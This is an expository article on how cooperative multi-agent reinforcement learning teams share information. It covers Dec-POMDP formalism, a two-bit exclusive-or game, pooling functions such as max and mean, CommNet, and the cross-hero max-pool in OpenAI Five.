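# Shared and Centralised Inputs in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

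## Cooperative agents and what each one sees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once, and all of them receive the same reward. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) lists applications including robot soccer teams, rescue teams and the routers of a communication network.

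Agents with a common reward have no conflict of interest, but each one usually perceives only part of the situation, its *local observation*, and the right action for one agent often depends on what another has perceived. Exchanging messages can help, but it can also take time from the task, as when two robots pushing a box together have to stop to communicate. Some designs therefore feed information from teammates directly into each agent's decision. With such a *shared input*, the agents don't have to compose messages, but the input must be available every time they act.

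### Policies, histories and critics

An agent's *policy*, or actor, is the function that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. The latest observation is often not enough, since a robot may have passed an obstacle two steps ago that it can no longer see. In general, the policy therefore takes as input the agent's *history*, which consists of its own observations and actions so far. In practice, a recurrent neural network keeps a running summary of that history. Policies that use only the latest observation are also common, but Amato (2026) warns in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that they can do arbitrarily worse than policies with a memory.

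Many training methods add a second network, the *critic*, which estimates V(h), the reward still to come after history h. Suppose an action earns reward r and leads to the longer history h′. The method then computes

δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A positive δ means that the action turned out better than the critic's estimate, and the update makes that action more likely in that history. A negative δ makes it less likely. The critic has no other job. Engineers can delete it after training and the policy will act exactly as before, so a critic may read information that no agent will have when it acts.

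### The decentralised model and its centralised counterpart

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, obtain it by extending the usual model of a single agent with incomplete information. In Amato's notation it is a tuple

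⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩.

The set I contains the n agents, and the set S contains the possible states of the world. At each step, every agent i picks an action from its set Aᵢ, forming the joint action **a** = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. This moves the world from state s to state s′ with probability T(s, **a**, s′) and earns the team a single shared reward R(s, **a**). Each agent then receives an observation from its set Oᵢ, and the function O gives the probability of each combination of observations. The process runs for H steps with discount factor γ.

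No agent sees the state or its teammates' observations or actions. The agents also do not see the reward while acting. Oliehoek and colleagues explain that a reward could reveal information about the state that the observations do not contain.

A solution is a *joint policy*: one local policy πᵢ per agent, from that agent's own history to that agent's own action. If the policies involve chance, the probability of a joint action is a product,

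π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ),

and each factor contains one agent's history and nothing else. This is what decentralised execution means formally. It leaves room for a good deal of central planning. One planner may work out all the policies in advance and hand them round, so that every agent knows the rules its teammates follow. What an agent cannot know is which observations those teammates have just fed into their rules. Chance is also dispensable in principle, since Oliehoek and colleagues prove that at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic.

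The centralised counterpart, the multi-agent POMDP, has the same tuple but a different policy, which takes the joint history **h** = ⟨h₁, …, hₙ⟩ of all agents' observations and actions and returns the joint action. Amato points out that a deterministic central policy can also be split into n policies, each of which maps the whole joint history to one agent's action. Together they produce the same joint actions as the central policy, because they all take the same input. Teams with shared inputs resemble this second form, since each agent chooses its own action using common information.

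Giving a controller more information can never lower the best score it can achieve, because it can ignore what it does not need. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the optimal values of the centralised problem are therefore upper bounds on those of the decentralised one. They also cite Pynadath and Tambe's result that sharing all observations at every step is optimal if communication is instant and carries no penalty.

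The benefit of sharing observations depends on the problem. In the decentralised tiger problem, a standard test, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and each agent that listens hears it on the correct side 85% of the time. After listening once, an agent is 85% sure where the tiger is. If two agents share what they heard and agree, the figure rises to about 97% (odds of 0.7225 to 0.0225), but it falls to 50% if they disagree. Even a controller that receives every observation therefore cannot be certain where the tiger is.

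Deciding separately also makes good policies harder to find. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is complete for nondeterministic exponential time with two or more agents, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The centralised problem is in PSPACE, and nobody has proved that it can't be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty of deciding separately arises because the best action for agent 1 after a given history depends on the rules agent 2 follows across all the histories agent 2 might be in. The number of possible policies also grows rapidly with the number of steps. With two possible observations, two actions and ten steps, one agent has 1,023 possible observation histories and 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies.

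### The two-bit game

A small Dec-POMDP shows the value of sharing observations. Two fair coin flips set two bits, b₁ and b₂. Agent 1 sees only b₁, and agent 2 sees only b₂. The agents then each name 0 or 1 at the same time. The team scores 1 if both name the exclusive-or of the two bits, b₁ ⊕ b₂, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. Otherwise it scores 0.

The game has four states, two observations and two actions per agent, and a single step. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) connects two-agent, one-step problems of this kind to the classical "team decision problem", which is NP-hard in general. Here, though, one can simply list the possibilities. An agent that sees one bit has four deterministic rules: always name 0, always name 1, copy its own bit, or flip it. That makes sixteen pairs, with these average scores:

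| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | Always 0 | Always 1 | Copy | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Copy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Flip | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For instance, if both agents always name 0, they win when the bits are 00 or 11, which is two of the four cases. No pair of strategies has a win rate above 0.5.

Randomising does not help. If agent 1 sees a 0, the correct answer is b₂, a fair coin that agent 1 has not seen. If it sees a 1, the correct answer is the opposite of b₂, which is just as uncertain. Whatever agent 1 names, it is right half the time, and the team cannot win unless agent 1 is right. The same holds if the agents roll dice or use a list of random numbers they agreed on beforehand, because neither depends on b₂.

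*Guess your neighbour's input* (Almeida, Bancal and colleagues, 2010) studies a physicists' version of this game, in which players on a ring each try to guess the next player's bit. With two players it is equivalent to the two-bit game, because an agent that knows its own bit guesses the exclusive-or correctly exactly when it guesses its partner's bit correctly. The paper's formula for the best score adds the probabilities of an input string and its negation, here 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The paper also proves that entangled quantum particles would not raise the score, and that with uniform, independent bits anything that beats the classical limit must carry a signal between the players. The limit of 0.5 therefore comes from missing information, and better training cannot raise it.

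If both agents see both bits, each computes b₁ ⊕ b₂ and names it, so the team scores 1 every time. The gain of 0.5 over not sharing is the *value of sharing* in this game.

Both agents need the extra bit, because if agent 1 sees both bits and agent 2 still sees only b₂, agent 2 is right half the time and the team stays at 0.5. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes such arrangements as a matrix of who sees whose observation. The identity matrix stands for decentralised execution and a matrix of ones for centralised execution. An entry between 0 and 1 is the probability that one agent's observation reaches another at a given step.

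### Three regimes of training and acting

Researchers classify methods by what information is available during learning and which of it is still available when the agents act. *MARLEM* (2026), a simulation framework for local energy markets, implements the three usual regimes so that users can compare them.

| Regime | What each policy receives when acting | What the critic receives while learning |
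|---|---|---|
| Centralised training and execution | The histories of all agents | The histories of all agents |
| Centralised training, decentralised execution (CTDE) | The agent's own history | Typically the histories of all agents, sometimes also the true state |
| Fully decentralised | The agent's own history | The agent's own history |

In all three regimes, the learning algorithm receives the common reward. CTDE is by far the most popular, because a simulator can usually supply every agent's observations during training even where the real setting cannot. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two widely used algorithms that differ in the critic's inputs. Independent PPO gives the policy and critic only local inputs, while MAPPO keeps the policies local but gives the critic information from all agents.

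The labels are less firm than they look in the table. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE, and he counts any use of extra information or coordination during learning as centralised training. *ACPO* (2026), a paper on a training method of that name, defines a CTDE policy as a map from the full state to one agent's action. Taken literally, this means that agents choose their actions separately but can all see the full state, which Amato's definition forbids. The Multi-Agent Transformer, a network that produces the team's actions one agent at a time, is often called a CTDE method in the literature, but Amato classes it as centralised execution because it needs every agent's observation whenever it acts.

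The safest test of decentralised execution is to check what inputs each policy receives when its agent acts. A team whose policies depend on a shared input fails this test, even if every agent has its own network and picks its own action.

### What "centralised" can refer to

Much of the confusion comes from the word "centralised", which people apply to the policy network's weights, the critic, and the policy's input. A team can have any one of these centralised without the other two.

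*Parameter sharing* means that all agents use one set of network weights, so every agent's experience trains the same network. It has become a standard way to handle large teams, although *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses the drawback that it couples all agents through a single representation and a single optimisation process. Sharing weights does not pass information between agents while they act, because each agent runs its own copy of the network on its own input. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, all agents use the same network to estimate the value of each action, but each agent's input contains only its own observation and an identifier.

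The identifier lets agents take different roles when they need to, since identical networks with identical inputs behave identically. It is usually a string of zeros with a single 1 at the agent's own position. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) points out that the string has one entry per agent, so the trained policy does not fit a team of another size. In the two-bit game, agents with shared weights and no identifier must follow the same deterministic rule, which confines them to the diagonal of the table of scores, where the best entry is still 0.5.

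Agents can use a centralised critic without sharing policy weights. In MADDPG, an early CTDE method, each agent has its own policy network and local input, while the critics take information from the whole team as input. *From Solo to Symphony* (2025) notes that in practice these critics often share one set of weights. In the two-bit game, a critic that receives both bits can value every outcome correctly, but the policies it trains still come from the same sixteen pairs, so the limit of 0.5 still applies.

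The two-bit game can be set up so that only the input to the agents' policies is centralised. Each agent sees both bits and has its own lookup table with four entries, one for each combination. The agents share no weights and can learn from the reward alone, without a critic, as in the early policy-gradient method REINFORCE. The shared input is enough to make a score of 1 possible.

Real systems mix these features. MAPPO usually combines shared weights and a centralised critic with local policy inputs, so a team can be "centralised" in two ways and still be unable to beat 0.5 in the two-bit game. Giving each policy all the agents' information would remedy this, but *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) observes that the input of a network that reads the joint history grows with the number of components and becomes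 prohibitively large at scale. Pooling can keep a shared input without that growth by combining the features of many agents into one vector of fixed size.

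## How pooling combines information from several agents

Concatenation, the obvious way to give a policy its teammates' information, joins the agents' feature vectors end to end in one long input. But a neural network has a fixed number of input slots, so one built for five agents cannot run with six. It also has separate weights for each slot, so it processes the same information differently if agents 2 and 3 swap places in the list. It has to learn from experience that both orders call for the same behaviour, and ten interchangeable agents can be listed in about 3.6 million orders.

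Hüttenrauch, Šošić and Neumann (2019) compared concatenated and pooled inputs in simulated swarms in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems*. With 50 pursuers and 5 evaders, the concatenated input became too long for learning to succeed, while policies with a pooled input learned the task. In an easier task, gathering at one point, pooled policies trained with 20 agents also worked with 100. In *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025) reported that a concatenating policy network grew from about 10,900 parameters to 23,700 when the team grew from four agents to eight. A pooling network grew from 11,700 to 13,200, mainly because each agent had more landmarks to observe in the larger game.

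### The pooling formulas

A function f of the agents' inputs is *permutation-invariant* if their order never matters:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x_σ(1), …, x_σ(n)) for every reordering σ.

A pooled vector stays the same when the agents are reordered. A policy for interchangeable agents should instead be *permutation-equivariant*, meaning that if two agents swap inputs, they also swap actions. A simple way to achieve this is to give each agent the pooled vector alongside its own features and run the same network for all of them.

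Before pooling, a shared encoder φ, usually a small neural network, turns each agent's input xⱼ into K features, φ₁(xⱼ) to φ_K(xⱼ). The pool then combines each feature across the n agents.

| Pool | Entry k of the pooled vector |
|---|---|
| Max | maxⱼ φₖ(xⱼ) |
| Mean | (1/n) Σⱼ φₖ(xⱼ) |
| Sum | Σⱼ φₖ(xⱼ) |
| Attention | Σⱼ wⱼ φₖ(xⱼ), with wⱼ = exp(s(xⱼ)) / Σₗ exp(s(xₗ)) |

In attention pooling, a second learned function s gives each agent a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weighted sum of the agents' features equals their mean when all the scores are equal, and is close to one agent's features when that agent's score is far above the rest.

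Softmax pooling, a relative of attention, uses the feature itself as the score, multiplied by a constant α, so each feature has its own weights:

Σⱼ exp(αφₖ(xⱼ)) φₖ(xⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(αφₖ(xⱼ)).

As Hüttenrauch and colleagues point out, this is the mean when α = 0. It approaches the maximum for large positive α and the minimum for large negative α.

### Three agents and an enemy

Suppose that three agents each produce three features: whether the agent sees an enemy, its health, and minus its health.

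| | Sees an enemy | Health | Minus health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| **Max** | 1 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| **Softmax, α = 1** | 0.84 | 0.65 | −0.48 |
| **Mean** | 0.67 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| **Sum** | 2 | 1.7 | −1.7 |

An agent can tell from the max-pooled vector (1, 0.9, −0.2) that at least one agent sees an enemy, that the healthiest agent has health 0.9 and that the weakest has health 0.2. The third feature is minus each agent's health, so taking its maximum picks out the lowest health. The agent can't tell who sees the enemy, or how many do. The pooled vector would stay the same if agent 3 lost sight of the enemy.

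The mean gives the fraction of the team that sees an enemy, here two thirds, so an agent that knows the team has three members can work out that two of them do. But a mean health of 0.57 would also fit three agents at 0.57 each, and including minus health adds no information because its mean is the same number with the sign flipped. The mean also dilutes rare events. If one agent in a hundred sees an enemy, the mean is only 0.01, while the maximum is still 1. The sum gives the count directly, but its scale grows with the team, so a network trained on small teams will receive values outside its training range in a large one.

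None of the pooled vectors in the table shows whether an agent that sees an enemy also has low health. The encoder can preserve this information by combining the two features for each agent before pooling. A fourth feature, "sees an enemy" times (1 − health), is 0 for agent 1, 0.8 for agent 2 and 0.4 for agent 3. The maximum, 0.8, shows that an agent at 0.2 health sees an enemy.

Identity can survive pooling too, if each agent has coordinates of its own. With two features per agent, enemy and health, the vector needs six coordinates:

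- Agent 1 writes (0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0).
- Agent 2 writes (0, 0, 1, 0.2, 0, 0).
- Agent 3 writes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.6).

Both the maximum and the sum are then (0, 0.9, 1, 0.2, 1, 0.6), which is a complete record of who observed what, and the mean is one third of it. A shared encoder can do this if each agent's input includes an identifier. Max-pooling also requires non-negative features, because the zeros from the other agents would otherwise replace any negative values. The drawback is that the vector again grows with the number of agents, so this is effectively concatenation. As a compromise, a learned encoder can use separate coordinates for the few facts whose source matters and shared coordinates for the rest.

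### CommNet

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced an early model of this type, CommNet. An encoder first turns agent j's observation into a hidden state hⱼ⁰. Then come several rounds of exchange, in which each agent computes

hⱼⁱ⁺¹ = fⁱ(hⱼⁱ, cⱼⁱ), where cⱼⁱ = (1/(J − 1)) Σ_{l≠j} hₗⁱ.

Here J is the number of agents, so cⱼⁱ is the mean of the other agents' hidden states. It is zero in the first round. After the last round, a decoder converts each agent's hidden state into probabilities for its actions, and the agent samples an action from them.

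All agents use the same weights, and dividing by J − 1 keeps the scale of the input steady when agents join or leave. In a local variant, each agent averages only over teammates within a certain range. Because the mean is differentiable, the training signal for one agent's action also flows back into the features its teammates contributed, so the designers don't have to specify what those features represent.

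CommNet was first tested on a lever game. Five agents, picked at random from a pool of 500, each pull one of five levers at the same moment, and the reward is proportional to the number of different levers pulled. Each agent sees only its own identity number. CommNet scored 0.94 out of 1 after reinforcement learning, and 0.99 after training on the correct answers. The same network scored 0.59 with the pooled input set to zero. This is a weak baseline because random pulls would average 0.67, but 0.94 is well above that too. A mean can be enough here because an agent only needs its rank among the five. If the features record which range of identity numbers each agent falls in, the mean gives the share of teammates with lower numbers.

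A traffic simulation allows a comparison between pooling and concatenation. Up to ten cars at a time cross a junction on a 14 × 14 grid. Each car sees only the cells around it, and a run fails if any cars collide within 40 steps. These are the average failure rates over five training runs:

| Network module | No shared input | Concatenation | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20.6% | 12.5% | 2.2% |
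| Simple recurrent | 19.5% | 34.8% | 7.6% |
| LSTM (recurrent, with longer memory) | 9.4% | 4.8% | 1.6% |

The concatenating controller could represent everything CommNet can, because CommNet's layers are a special case of the controller's layers, with many weights tied. It still did worse than CommNet in every comparison. With the simple recurrent module it did worse than no sharing, although its results varied widely. On a harder map with four connected junctions, CommNet had only a small advantage over unshared inputs, with a failure rate of 22.5% against 26.9% and standard deviations of about 6 points.

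Many of the vectors that the trained cars contributed were close to zero. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that this is because the cars share one channel, where many simultaneous messages would be hard to understand. When cars with nothing to report contribute near-zero vectors, the few useful vectors remain readable, though the division by J − 1 still shrinks them as the team grows.

### Pooling in the two-bit game

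If each agent in the two-bit game keeps its own bit and also receives a pool of both agents' features, the score depends on what goes into the pool.

| Bits | Correct answer | Max of b | Max of (b, 1 − b) | Mean of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| **Best score** | | **0.75** | **1** | **1** |

When the raw bits are max-pooled, the agents can name the pooled value, which wins in three cases out of four and loses when the bits are 11. No other rule does better. When agent 1 holds a 1, the pooled value is 1 whatever agent 2 holds, so agent 1 has the same input for 10 and 11. The correct answers for these two cases are different, so agent 1 can't be right in both.

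If each agent also contributes the complement of its bit, 1 − b, the agents can always win by both naming 1 exactly when the pooled vector is (1, 1). This is the same technique as using minus health. The second feature is unnecessary with mean pooling, because the mean of the bits alone distinguishes the three rows of the table.

Softmax pooling moves from the mean towards the maximum as α increases. At α = 1, unequal bits pool to 0.73 and two ones pool to 1, so the agents can still win every time. At α = 10, unequal bits pool to 0.99995, which still differs from 1, but a trained network would struggle to use the difference.

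The achievable score also depends on which agents are included in the pool. CommNet leaves the receiving agent out of its own pool, so with two agents the pool contains only the teammate's bit, and any of the functions allows a score of 1.

With a third agent, max-pooling has a limit that better features can't remove. Without identifiers, its output depends on which values occur but not on how often. Suppose the correct answer is the exclusive-or of three bits, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd, and the pool covers all three agents. The bits 1, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0 contain the same two values, so every feature has the same maximum in both cases. Agent 1 holds a 1 in both, so it can't tell them apart, although the correct answers are 1 and 0. Mean-pooling still works because the mean determines the number of ones.

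### What a pooled vector can represent

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that if the inputs come from a countable set, every permutation-invariant function can be written as

f(X) = ρ(Σ_{x∈X} φ(x)),

for some encoder φ and some final function ρ. The idea resembles the separate coordinates above. Number all possible inputs, and let each one that is present mark its own digit in a single long decimal. The sum then records exactly which inputs are there, and ρ can compute anything from it.

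One pooled number is therefore enough in principle, but only with unlimited precision and functions so discontinuous that no neural network can approximate them. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where φ and ρ must be continuous. If M agents each contribute one real number, M entries in the pooled vector are necessary and sufficient to cover every continuous permutation-invariant function. With fewer entries, the model's worst-case error on some functions is no lower than that of a model that always outputs 0. Agents usually contribute vectors of observations instead of single numbers. According to the survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), the same formula can approximate every continuous permutation-invariant function of a fixed number of such vectors as closely as desired.

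The requirement of M entries is for the worst case, and many useful functions need far fewer. For example, a sum needs all M entries to represent the maximum exactly, but only one to approximate it. The approximation adds up exp(βx) over the agents, takes the logarithm and divides by β. Its error is at most (ln M)/β, which is 0.016 for five agents and β = 100.

Pooling also preserves information more easily when inputs can take only finitely many values, as the mean of the raw bits showed. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Krishnamachari, 2026) applies this to messages between agents. If messages have finite precision, a sum of suitable learned features preserves the whole collection of messages. Averaging the messages themselves does not, since 0 and 1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5.

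The theory of max-pooling comes from computer vision. In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) classify objects from unordered clouds of points in space. They prove that an encoder, a max pool with enough features and a final network can approximate any set function that is continuous in the Hausdorff distance. Two sets are close in this distance if every point of each has a near neighbour in the other. The condition excludes functions, such as the mean, that depend on how many points lie in one place. In a continuous version of the three-bit problem, the sets {0, 0.01, 1} and {0, 0.99, 1} are only 0.01 apart, but their means are 0.34 and 0.66.

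They also prove that at most K of the inputs fully determine a max-pooled vector with K features, because each feature needs only one input to reach its maximum. In the three-agent example, agents 1 and 2 supply all the maxima, so removing agent 3 would not change the pooled vector. Adding a new agent would change it only if one of that agent's features exceeded the current maximum. With five agents and a hundred features, the bound does not rule out any agent's influence, since each may supply at least one maximum. In a swarm of a thousand agents with the same pool, at least nine hundred have no influence at any given moment, and one faulty agent with a high value can set a feature for the whole swarm.

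Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, prove a limitation of mean-pooling. Suppose the shared input is c = ψ(μ), where μ is the mean of the agents' encoded observations and ψ is any function. Two situations with the same μ then have the same c, so no choice of ψ works if good coordination requires a different c in each. They conclude that a single mean-pooling of fixed width cannot represent a target that depends on pairwise or higher-order structure among the agents. They regard the mean as exact only in the limit of very many interchangeable agents that interact weakly.

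The proof is correct for a given encoder, but the conclusion is too broad if the encoder can learn. Two agents at 0.5 health each have the same mean health as two agents at 0.2 and 0.8. If the encoder also outputs the square of health, the means of that feature are 0.25 and 0.34, and the pool separates the two situations. The exclusive-or depends on a pair of bits, and the mean of one feature is enough to compute it. Wagstaff and colleagues showed that, with a fixed width, pooling cannot represent *every* target once the team is large enough. Zhao and colleagues themselves accept that a single pass could represent the target if the width could grow.

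A function that a network can represent may still be hard to learn. For example, agents may need to know whether any two of them are about to collide. An encoder that sees one agent at a time cannot compute this, so the pooled output has to contain enough detail for the next network to reconstruct every agent's position. Another approach is to pool over pairs, with an encoder that sees two agents together. Wagstaff and colleagues class self-attention, in which each agent weights the others by comparing their features with its own, as a variant of this approach. They add that the theoretical benefit of larger groups is partly speculative, though the popularity of pairs suggests that it is real. Pooling over pairs also requires more computation, since five agents form 20 ordered pairs and a hundred agents form 9,900.

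### Which pooling function works best

Different pooling methods have performed best in different experiments. Qi and colleagues compared several in an otherwise unchanged network that classified shapes into 40 categories. Max-pooling reached 87.1% accuracy, the mean 83.8% and an attention-weighted sum 83.0%. A network that took each shape's points concatenated in arbitrary order reached 24.2%.

Hüttenrauch and colleagues got the opposite ranking in their swarms. Each agent observed the distance, bearing and orientation of all the others. A one-layer encoder with 64 features processed these observations, and its outputs were combined by mean, softmax (α = 1) or max-pooling. In the gathering task, with 20 agents, all three methods eventually found good solutions. The mean was fastest on average, and max-pooling was slightly worse. In the pursuit task, ten agents chased an evader that moved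 twice as fast as they did. In some training runs, the pursuers ended up circling the evader without ever catching it. The mean produced a successful catching strategy in 10 of 16 runs, softmax in 6 and max-pooling in 4. Even among the successful runs, max-pooling performed clearly worse.

Sixteen runs is a small sample, and a gap as wide as 10 against 4 would turn up about 7% of the time even if the mean and the maximum were equally good. The learning curves also show only the best five runs of each kind, which makes a method that rarely succeeds look better than it is.

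Xu and colleagues ran a toy test without reinforcement learning, described in their appendix. Each of N agents has an input xᵢ of two random numbers between 0 and N, and the network must output xᵢ plus the mean, sum or maximum of all the agents' inputs. They compared a concatenating network with six pooling networks, which used the mean, sum or max, each with and without a tanh function that keeps the pooled term between −1 and 1. They ran the test for N = 5, 10 and 20, with three random seeds.

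| Target | Best network |
|---|---|
| Own input + mean | Mean pool with tanh |
| Own input + sum | Mean pool without tanh |
| Own input + maximum | Max pool with tanh |
| Own input + average of all three | Mean pool with tanh |

The second row surprised the researchers, but it has a simple explanation. For a fixed team size, the sum is N times the mean, so both pools carry the same information, and the mean has a steadier scale. The last row is the main support for their choice of the mean as an all-purpose pool, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. With 20 agents, the sum varies from sample to sample about 28 times as much as the maximum, so the "mixed" target is almost entirely a sum and hardly tests whether a mean can replace a maximum.

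Differences in what the tasks require explain most of the disagreement between these experiments. To recognise a chair, a network has to know whether the surface passes through certain regions, but not how many points the scanner recorded there, so max pooling is suitable. Agents that have to gather need the centre of the group, which mean pooling provides by averaging their positions.

In the pursuit task, the reward formula is a poor guide to the choice of pool. The reward depends only on the distance between the evader and the closest pursuer, which suggests pooling with an extreme value, but every pursuer can already see the evader. To catch an evader twice as fast as themselves, the successful teams spread out, formed a ring and then tightened it, which requires each agent to know how its teammates are distributed.

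The pools also differ in training. Under max-pooling, only the agent with the largest value for a feature receives a training signal for it, whereas under mean-pooling every agent receives one, scaled by 1/n. This may partly explain why fewer max-pooling runs discovered how to catch the evader, though the experiment did not separate this effect from the difference in information.

A designer who does not know which statistics a task requires can supply both a max-pooled and a mean-pooled vector, which makes the input wider. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, used max-pooling.

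## OpenAI Five: pooled inputs in a team of five Dota 2 players

OpenAI trained the five agents of OpenAI Five from June 2018 to April 2019, and the agents then beat the world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the final system in enough detail to trace what each agent received from its teammates. Most of this information came from the game, which already shares it within a team. The pooled inputs were a small addition, and their effect is hard to judge.

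### The game

Dota 2 is a real-time game in which two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and makes it stronger by collecting gold and experience. Weak computer-controlled units called creeps walk along three lanes towards the enemy base. Much of the teamwork is deciding when to group up for an attack and when to spread out, because a team that keeps all five heroes in one lane gives up the gold in the other two.

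A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times per game.

A team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and "fog of war" hides the rest. All five players on the team see whatever any one hero sees. In terms of the two-bit game, the game engine gives both bits to both agents. The information the agents lack is mostly about their opponents, and sharing within the team cannot supply it.

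OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without the items that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts controlled item purchases and the order in which heroes improved their abilities.

### What each hero's network receives

Five copies of one network control the five heroes. They share all 159 million weights, but each has its own LSTM state, its memory of the game so far. At every step, a copy receives 1,200 categorical values and 14,534 numbers, most of which describe units on the map. The input has room for 189 units, including heroes, creeps and buildings, and gives the position, recent health, speed and attack strength of each. For heroes, it also gives details such as their items and the time until they can use each ability again. If an enemy hero disappears into the fog, the input repeats what the team last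 saw of it.

These values are the same for all five copies, with a few exceptions:

| Input that differs between heroes | Contents | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby map | Terrain, creeps and area spells on an 8 × 8 grid around the hero | 512 |
| Previous action | The action this copy last chose, and its target | 310 |
| Relation to each unit | Distance and direction, who is attacking whom, arrival time of projectiles | 7 for each of 189 units |
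| Units in the way | Creeps and heroes between this hero and each hero in the game | 4 for each of 10 heroes |

Berner and colleagues call this a very small number of features. There are few kinds of feature, but some are repeated for every unit, so they total about 2,200 values, roughly a seventh of the input.

The other copies could work out most of the 2,200 values for themselves. Every copy receives the positions of all the heroes and all visible units, so it can in principle calculate how far a teammate is from a tower. The information most likely to be private is a hero's previous action and the area spells around it, since neither appears elsewhere in the list of inputs. Even the previous action soon shows in the shared inputs, when the teammate moves or starts an attack.

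Because the copies share their weights, each one also needs an identifier. OpenAI Five uses an *embedding*, a learned list of numbers that describes the hero the copy controls.

### The cross-hero pool

From input to action, the data in each copy go through five steps:

1. Small networks process the units, items, abilities and maps, and combine the results into one long vector that describes the state of the game.
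2. The copy appends the embedding of the hero it controls.
3. A fully connected layer, in which every output can depend on every input, turns this into a new vector.
4. The *cross-hero pool* takes the first 25% of that vector in all five copies and keeps the largest value for each entry.
5. The LSTM combines the result with the copy's memory, and its state determines the probabilities of the hero's possible actions.

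After step 4, a quarter of the vector is the same in all five copies, while the other three quarters come from each copy's own input. Suppose that one of the pooled entries is high when a copy's previous action was to teleport. If hero 3 has just teleported, the five values might be 0, 0, 0.9, 0 and 0, and all five copies then continue with 0.9. This value indicates that a hero teleported, but not which one, unless the layer in step 3 has learned to use a separate entry for each hero. It could learn this because its inputs include the hero's embedding. What the real entries represented is unknown.

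Berner and colleagues say they added the pool so that each copy could respond, "if needed", to the inputs that differ in the other copies. The pool was therefore a precaution, and it covered the small part of the input that the game did not already share.

The pool comes before the LSTM, so the copies share features of the current moment but not their memories, which seem to contain the team's longer-term plans. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small networks to predict future events from the LSTM states alone, and found evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds before the heroes carried them out. In one game, the networks predicted the team's attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds ahead. Berner and colleagues made similar predictions separately for each hero. For several buildings, all five copies predicted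 that their hero would join the attack, and all five heroes did. For a few others, the predictions left out one or two heroes, who were busy elsewhere.

The pool cannot pass such a plan directly from one LSTM to another. A plan can reach the pool only after it has affected an action, which then enters the next step's input as the previous action. A simpler possibility is that the five copies form compatible plans separately, since they have the same weights and have received almost the same inputs throughout the game.

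The critic has the same inputs as the policy, because it estimates future reward from the same LSTM state that produces the actions. OpenAI Five therefore isn't an example of centralised training with decentralised execution. It centralises the weights and part of the policy's input, and each copy needs values from its teammates' copies whenever it acts. AlphaStar, a StarCraft II system from about the same time, did give its critic information hidden from its policy, and Berner and colleagues call this a promising direction for Dota 2.

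### When the pool appeared

OpenAI published two diagrams of the network in 2018. The first, dated 6 June (OpenAI, 2018), shows no connection between the five players' networks. The second, dated 6 August (OpenAI, 2018), has a box labelled "max-pool across Players".

| | 6 June 2018 | 6 August 2018 | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM units | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Distances to each unit | From all allied and enemy heroes | From the current player | From the controlled hero |
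| Pool across heroes | None | 512 of 2,048 values | First 25% of the vector |

Both diagrams contain several other max-pools, which are easy to confuse with this one. They combine the units or items *within* one copy's input so that the network can handle lists of varying length, and they pass no information between copies.

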